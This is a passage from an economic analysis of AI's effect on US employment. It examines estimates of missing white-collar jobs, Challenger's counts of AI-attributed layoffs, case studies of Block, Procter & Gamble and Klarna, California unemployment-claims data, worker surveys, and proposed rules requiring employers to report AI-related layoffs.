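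*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) projects white-collar employment forward from its growth between 2005 and 2019. On that path there would now be about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is 31.9 million, about 4.5% lower. Only about 700,000 of the missing jobs existed in April 2023 and have since gone. Irwin and Brown write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", which fits the payroll evidence on young people.

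The estimated gap depends heavily on when the trend starts. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) uses 2010 to 2019 and estimates a gap of 2.3 million jobs. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, uses 2015 to 2019, when employment in these sectors grew by 1.9% a year, and estimates about 3 million. The estimates may not cover exactly the same jobs, but the starting year alone can make a large difference. For example, 30 million jobs would grow to 34.2 million in seven years at 1.9% a year, but to only 32.2 million at 1%.

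The longer trend is the more cautious choice because it includes both the Great Recession and the recovery. Levanon argues that the steady growth from 2015 to 2019 shows how fast these sectors normally expand. But unemployment was falling in those years, and employers could hire people who had been out of work, which can't continue indefinitely.

A Chicago Fed working paper, *"Missing" Workers and "Missing" Jobs Since the Pandemic* (2022), shows how much this can matter. In October 2022, total employment was more than 5 million below its pre-pandemic trend. The shortfall attributable to the business cycle was only 810,000 once the researchers stopped assuming that unemployment would keep falling and more people would keep joining the labour force. The white-collar estimates may have the same problem, especially now that the labour force is shrinking. But slow labour-force growth can't be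 the whole explanation, since other sectors added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023.

Irwin and Brown report that the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Levanon is more doubtful about over-hiring. White-collar employment had only just caught up with his trend line by late 2022, so by that measure there was no excess to correct. The gap also extends well beyond technology. The information sector is short about 246,000 jobs, compared with 735,000 in finance and about 2 million in professional and business services.

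But whether employers over-hired depends on the same choice of trend. Based on the figures in the November report, there were about 32.6 million white-collar jobs in April 2023. If the report's trend line rises by 1% a year, it was at about 32.3 million that month, so employers had about 300,000 more workers than the trend. Cutting those extra workers would explain part of the 700,000 fall, but it would only bring employment back to the trend line. Over-hiring can't explain why employment is now 1.5 million below the line, unless the line is too high.

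The sectors' output kept growing while their employment fell, so each worker produced more. AI could explain this, but so could older software, simpler procedures and work sent abroad. According to Axios, companies cut excess staff in 2023, then learned to operate with fewer people, and only in 2025 began to use AI for further savings or to expect such savings soon. LinkedIn found that companies were also moving work to other countries, especially India.

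Another weakness of Levanon's figures is that not all of the missing jobs are office jobs. Professional and business services include temporary staff, cleaners and security guards as well as lawyers and consultants.

The November report's evidence on job advertisements is more closely tied to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. The shift is modest, since an average share of 20%, for example, would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. Remote work could also explain some of the shift.

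## Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Employers sometimes say why they cut jobs, which payroll records and the unemployment rate don't show, and a growing number have named AI. Their statements link AI to particular job cuts more directly than any comparison of occupations can, but employers choose what to say and often have something to gain from how they say it.

### When AI causes a layoff

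An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut for which the employer names AI as a reason. AI causes a layoff only if the layoff would not have happened at that time without AI. Announcements show which layoffs employers attribute to AI, but researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it.

Suppose an insurer dismisses 20 of its 100 claims handlers and says AI is the reason. Any of four things could have happened.

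| What happened at the insurer | Would it have dismissed them without AI? | Does AI do their work? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system already settles simple claims, and 80 people can handle the rest | No | Yes |
| Managers expect to have such a system next year | No | Not yet, and perhaps never |
| The insurer needs money for an AI project and saves it on staff | No | No |
| The insurer lost a large customer and has fewer claims to handle | Yes | No |

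AI caused the layoffs in every case except the one where the employer lost a customer, but it replaced claims handlers only where the system was already settling claims. If managers cut staff in anticipation of a system that then performs worse than they expected, they will have to hire again or let claims pile up.

Layoffs can also have more than one cause. If losing the customer would have led the insurer to cut 12 jobs and the AI system made another 8 unnecessary, AI caused 8 of the 20 layoffs. A count based on the insurer's announcement would probably attribute all 20 to AI, or none.

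### Challenger's count

Most news reports on AI layoffs use figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. It has counted AI as a separate reason since 2023.

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They named AI as a reason for 20,992 of them (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026). The table compares November with earlier months, including the record in May (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report*, 2026), and with the previous year's total (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report*, 2025).

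| Period | AI-attributed cuts | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |

Employers have attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI since 2023, two-thirds of them in 2026. AI-attributed cuts rose 160% from a year earlier, while all announced cuts fell 41% to 692,510.

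AI's share therefore rose partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI would have been 12% of it instead of 21%. More than half of the fall in the total came from government employers, whose announced cuts dropped by 92% for reasons with no obvious connection to AI.

### Why the count is a weak measure

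AI-attributed job cuts were more than 16 times as high in November as in October. The count swings because a few large announcements can make up most of it, not because AI's ability to do people's jobs changes that much in a month.

Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of the job cuts attributed to AI in November 2026. The consumer goods company wants to reduce its product supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030 and gives AI as one reason, according to Human Resources Director. Announced cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later. If Procter & Gamble accounts for that whole increase of about 14,400, and Challenger attributed all of it to AI, the company's plan makes up more than two-thirds of the month's AI total. The other cuts attributed to AI would come to about 6,600, close to the 6,280 of November 2025.

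Challenger records a cut in the month an employer announces it, even if the job will last several more years. The employer may change its plans in that time, and some of the workers will leave voluntarily.

Challenger also seems to give each cut a single reason. The 25,107 cuts that employers blamed on market and economic conditions in November and the 20,992 they blamed on AI add up to the combined total for both. If a company gives three reasons for a cut, it would be counted under only one, and that choice can move thousands of jobs between categories.

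In *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs*, last updated in October 2026, Duarte (2025) counts more than 170,000 employees affected in 2026. Challenger's figures imply about 120,000 by the end of September. Duarte includes companies that named automation as well as AI, which could explain some of the gap.

### How the count compares with all layoffs

American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in October 2026, according to official JOLTS figures reported in webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). Employers attributed an average of about 13,000 cuts a month to AI in 2026, equal to 0.8% of October's total. The record month for these cuts was May, when they equaled 2.4% of October's total.

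JOLTS counts people fired for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs as well as ordinary layoffs, so AI-attributed cuts are a larger share of ordinary layoffs than 0.8%. Challenger's count leaves out job cuts that employers don't announce. Its November total for all reasons was less than a twentieth of a typical month's layoffs and discharges. There is little reason to think AI plays as large a part in unannounced layoffs as in announced ones, because most unannounced layoffs are at restaurants, builders and other employers with few jobs exposed to AI. But the Challenger data are too limited to rule out an equal part, in which case AI would account for hundreds of thousands of layoffs a month.

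Layoffs in official data fell by 324,000 over the year to October, while those attributed to AI rose. The information sector recorded 25,000 more layoffs and discharges in October than in September, but one month's change in one sector is weak evidence of a trend. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs wrote in November that an "AI-driven layoff wave" had yet to arrive. They expected AI to displace more workers after 2027.

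### Reasons to exaggerate AI's role, and to hide it

Cutting staff because sales are falling is bad news for a company's investors, but the same cut sounds like good management if the company says AI lets it do the same work with fewer people. Companies that sell AI have another reason to say this, since their own layoffs can serve as an advertisement for it.

SIEPR suggests that some of the layoffs companies blame on AI were really made to free up cash for AI investment or to undo pandemic over-hiring. It cites Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who has called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for overstaffed companies. Neither man is neutral, since both have a financial interest in public goodwill towards AI.

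Other employers have reasons not to mention AI when they cut jobs. Blaming AI can anger customers and frighten the remaining staff, whose help the company needs to make the system work. It may also attract regulators. An employer that reduces staff by leaving posts empty doesn't have to explain anything. Human resources executives cited by SIEPR say that AI's effects are easier to see in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, and Challenger's count includes neither.

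A listed technology company probably has more to gain from publicly naming AI as a reason for layoffs, while a hospital or a local bank probably has more to lose. Because Challenger's count relies on public announcements, it is more likely to overstate AI's role in the layoffs it includes. It is also more likely to miss AI's role in other layoffs, many of which it doesn't count.

### A test for individual layoffs

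Six questions help to tell whether AI already does the work of the people an employer has dismissed.

| Question | Suggests that AI does the work | Suggests another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the employer name the tasks? | "The system now settles claims under $1,000" | "AI is changing how we work" |
| Was the system in use before the cut? | Staff had used it for months | The employer has just bought it, or plans to |
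| Do the cuts fall on exposed roles? | Mostly claims handlers | The same percentage in every department |
| Does output hold up? | As many claims settled, as accurately | Backlogs, complaints or fewer products |
| Does the work go to other people? | No | The employer rehires, uses contractors or moves the work abroad |
| Did similar employers without the system also cut? | No | Yes, by about as much |

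An outsider can often answer the first three questions on the day of the announcement. Answering the others may take a year or more, and by then few people are still paying attention.

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) argues that a company's plan looks much like plain cost cutting if the company can't say which work it is redesigning or which skills it is building. But vague wording doesn't prove that a company's claim is false, because it may not want to tell its competitors which tasks it has automated.

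Comparing similar employers comes closest to measuring AI-caused layoffs as defined here, because it gives some idea of what would have happened without AI. If the insurer cut 20% of its claims handlers while rivals without such a system cut 15%, AI probably accounts for about 5 of the 20 percentage points. Like the studies of firms that adopt AI, this comparison is misleading if the rivals lost customers to the insurer because of its AI or were preparing to adopt AI themselves.

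Asking whether the layoffs hit exposed roles is the least informative of the six questions at a software company, where nearly everyone has an exposed job. It is more useful at a bank or a manufacturer, which also employs many people whose work AI can't do.

### Block

Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, announced in February 2026 that it would cut about 40% of its staff, from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey, who runs Block, said that the business was strong and that AI tools combined with smaller teams had changed what it takes to run a company. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) lists Block with Snap and Atlassian among technology companies that cited AI for large layoffs.

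Block was clearly using AI before the cut, having released its own AI agent, Goose, about a year earlier. But Dorsey described a new way of working in general rather than particular tasks that AI had taken over. He also said the cut would get Block ahead of a change he expected most companies to face within a year, which suggests that the decision was at least partly based on what AI would do later.

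The size of the cut supports the same conclusion. For 60% of the staff to produce as much as before, each remaining person must produce two-thirds more (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). Studies reviewed by SIEPR found that AI sped up software development by 10 to 30%, depending on the firm. Those studies used older tools, and coding agents can do far more, but not everyone at a payments company writes software. Block may also have stopped some of its projects and so need less output.

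Over-hiring is a serious rival explanation for Block's job cuts. Its staff more than tripled between 2019 and 2023, and Dorsey has acknowledged that it hired too many people during the pandemic. Similar companies also cut heavily. Blumenfeld reports that financial technology companies announced 15,034 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up 254% from a year earlier. If Challenger counts Block in that group, the total without Block's roughly 4,000 cuts is still about 11,000, more than double the previous year's. Some of those companies also use AI, so these figures don't show that Block would have made the same cut without it.

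AI very likely affected how many people Block dismissed and when, but the public evidence does not show that AI was already doing the work of 4,000 people.

### Procter & Gamble

The Procter & Gamble plan is mostly about the future. If the company expects to need workers until 2029, it can't have replaced them with a system in 2026. The target is also loose, ranging from 20% to 30% of jobs in product supply.

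Product supply includes planning and buying as well as making and moving goods. Planners score high on exposure to language models, while people who run packing lines score low. If robots and better machinery replace the packers, the company may fairly call it automation, but those cuts would be little evidence of generative AI's effect. The share of the cuts that falls on office roles will be better evidence of that effect than the total.

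The plan doesn't have to involve many layoffs either. If 6% of the staff leave each year and the company replaces none of them, the workforce shrinks by 22% in four years (1 − 0.94⁴). Procter & Gamble could then meet the lower end of its target without laying anyone off, and JOLTS would record only quits and retirements, even though Challenger has already counted the cuts.

So far, this is a case of expected automation. It can be judged later by whether the factories maintain production with fewer people, and whether other household-goods makers shrink as much despite automating less.

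### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has given the most specific account of the three. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that problems took under 2 minutes to solve instead of 11.

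Klarna's claim does well on the first half of the test because the company named the task, the system was already running, and customer service is among the most exposed occupations. But the figure of 700 was an estimate of the work the system did, not a count of layoffs. Outside contractors employed most of Klarna's agents, so any jobs lost would mostly have been at those contractors. Klarna's own staff fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, largely because it stopped replacing people who left.

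In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again so that customers could always reach a person.

Klarna's AI assistant kept handling most chats after the company began rehiring, and by late 2025 Klarna estimated that it did the work of more than 850 agents. AI seems to have permanently replaced a large amount of simple work, while the company went too far in using it for the rest. Announcements from February 2024 don't cover the rehiring, and those from May 2025 don't show how much work stayed with AI, so a count based on either would be incomplete.

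Klarna's mistake may be common among employers that act on a forecast. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their headcount, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later (*AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 2026).

### Layoffs in California's benefit records

Researchers can avoid relying on employers' explanations by looking at who claims unemployment benefits. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) do this in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. They use the occupation each person reports when filing to sort claims into high, moderate and low AI exposure, once with the 2023 exposure score and once with records of Claude use.

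The claims data show no statewide surge in claims from occupations with high exposure on the 2023 score. These occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims from 2023 to 2025, compared with 27.8% from 2017 to 2019, and the increase is not statistically significant.

Some groups did worse. Among people with a bachelor's degree, claims from highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. They then fell, but were still about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed higher than in the rest of the state.

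The peak came too early for AI to be the main cause, since few companies had reorganised around it by the summer of 2023. In the Bay Area, the average AI exposure of people filing claims had started to rise several months before ChatGPT's release. Both facts fit the end of the technology hiring boom better than they fit AI. Hyman and colleagues agree that the first rise probably reflects the aftermath of the pandemic, but they find it harder to attribute the high claims in 2026 to the same cause. Their argument is fair, though high interest rates and a slow job market for graduates could also have kept claims high.

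The payroll evidence points mainly to reduced hiring, but the study's benefit records suggest that layoffs also rose among exposed graduates, since people can claim benefits only after losing a job. Hyman and colleagues find no larger increase among young people, but many young people haven't worked long enough to qualify, so the records provide little evidence about beginners.

Hyman and colleagues tested whether the records can detect AI layoffs by examining six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. Their former staff had been filing about 100 claims a week. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high for several weeks. A disproportionate number came from people in highly exposed jobs. About 58% of those laid off filed a claim within ten weeks.

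This shows that mass layoffs appear quickly in the records. It is weaker evidence that the records can be used to identify AI as the cause. The researchers chose the six partly based on what the companies said, and from a list of layoffs in technology, where most staff have exposed jobs anyway. Layoffs at a technology company that had lost a customer would have produced much the same jump.

Unemployment claims from highly exposed occupations have stayed steady since. Their three-month average was about 49,800 a month in October 2026, down from 50,500 in September, according to the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026). Claims also did not jump after May, when Challenger counted a record number of job cuts attributed to AI. The average was about 52,300 in June, 52,800 in July and 52,200 in August.

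The job cuts announced in May could still have happened. California accounts for about 20% of all announced cuts, so its share of May's 38,579 would be about 7,700. If 58% of those people filed claims, the roughly 4,500 claims would raise a three-month average by 1,500, or 3%. Ordinary monthly changes are about that large, so layoffs would have to be several times Challenger's count before the records could reveal them.

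### What workers say

The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,250 American workers online for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon between July 30 and August 4, 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI (Dixon, *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, 2026).

Three percent of the country's 164 million employed people would be almost 5 million, about 23 times Challenger's total since 2023. Some of the difference must come from unannounced layoffs and from freelancers who lost clients.

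Error may explain the rest. In this sample, 3% is about 38 people, and sampling error alone means the true figure could be between 2 and 4%. Careless answers also matter more when the true figure is low. If 1% of workers had lost a job to AI, and another 2% ticked the wrong box or misread the question, the survey would still show 3%. Workers also rarely know why their employer dismissed them. Many will have heard the reason from the employer, so Dixon's figure isn't wholly independent of what employers say.

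The survey is best read as a rough upper limit on job losses from AI. It is hard to reconcile with AI having already cost a tenth of workers their jobs, but it is consistent with losses much larger than Challenger's count.

Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* reports on a Gallup survey that asked about AI use rather than the causes of layoffs. The survey found that 62% of laid-off workers used AI once a year or less, and that people who rarely use it may be more likely to lose their jobs. Employers may be keeping the staff who use AI, but people who never use it more often work in shops, warehouses and construction, where layoffs are common for other reasons. Differences between industries matter less in Gallup's comparison within technology, where rare users were three times as likely as regular users to have been laid off. Even there, people who use AI a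 lot may differ in seniority or type of work.

### Making employers report

Several governments have tried to get better information by asking employers. The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. New York has its own version of the law, and in 2025 the state began asking on its notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the layoffs.

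In the first year, no employer named AI in a New York mass-layoff notice, according to the National Law Review. Some under-reporting seems likely. Employers attributed about 5% of announced job cuts nationwide to AI in 2025. If AI had also contributed to 5% of New York's notices, and every employer answered truthfully, the chance that none of 100 notices named AI would be under 1%. The true share of notices could be lower, since a few large companies account for most AI-attributed cuts. Companies may also be more willing to credit AI in front of investors than on a government form, where a false answer could have legal consequences.

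California has considered going further. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a state agency to recommend within 180 days how to change the state's layoff-notice law to deal with AI, but the order created no new duties for employers, according to Human Resources Director's *Is California a preview of what AI does*. A separate bill, SB 951, would make employers notify the government when they stop hiring for a role because of AI. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state would publish the notices, and workers displaced by technology would have the first chance to bid for other jobs with the same employer. The hiring rule is unusual and would address the largest gap in the data, since leaving a post unfilled triggers no layoff notice. It would also be hard to enforce, because an employer that stops advertising for junior analysts could attribute the decision to slow business.

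U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their jobs to the Department of Labor every quarter. The reports would cover both layoffs and positions left unfilled because of AI.

All of these rules ask employers to judge what caused their layoffs, and New York's first year suggests that this may produce little information. Employers could instead report facts that are easier to check, such as which occupations they are cutting, which AI systems those staff used and since when, and whether contractors or an office abroad will take over any of the work. Researchers could then compare the answers with those of similar employers that don't use AI.
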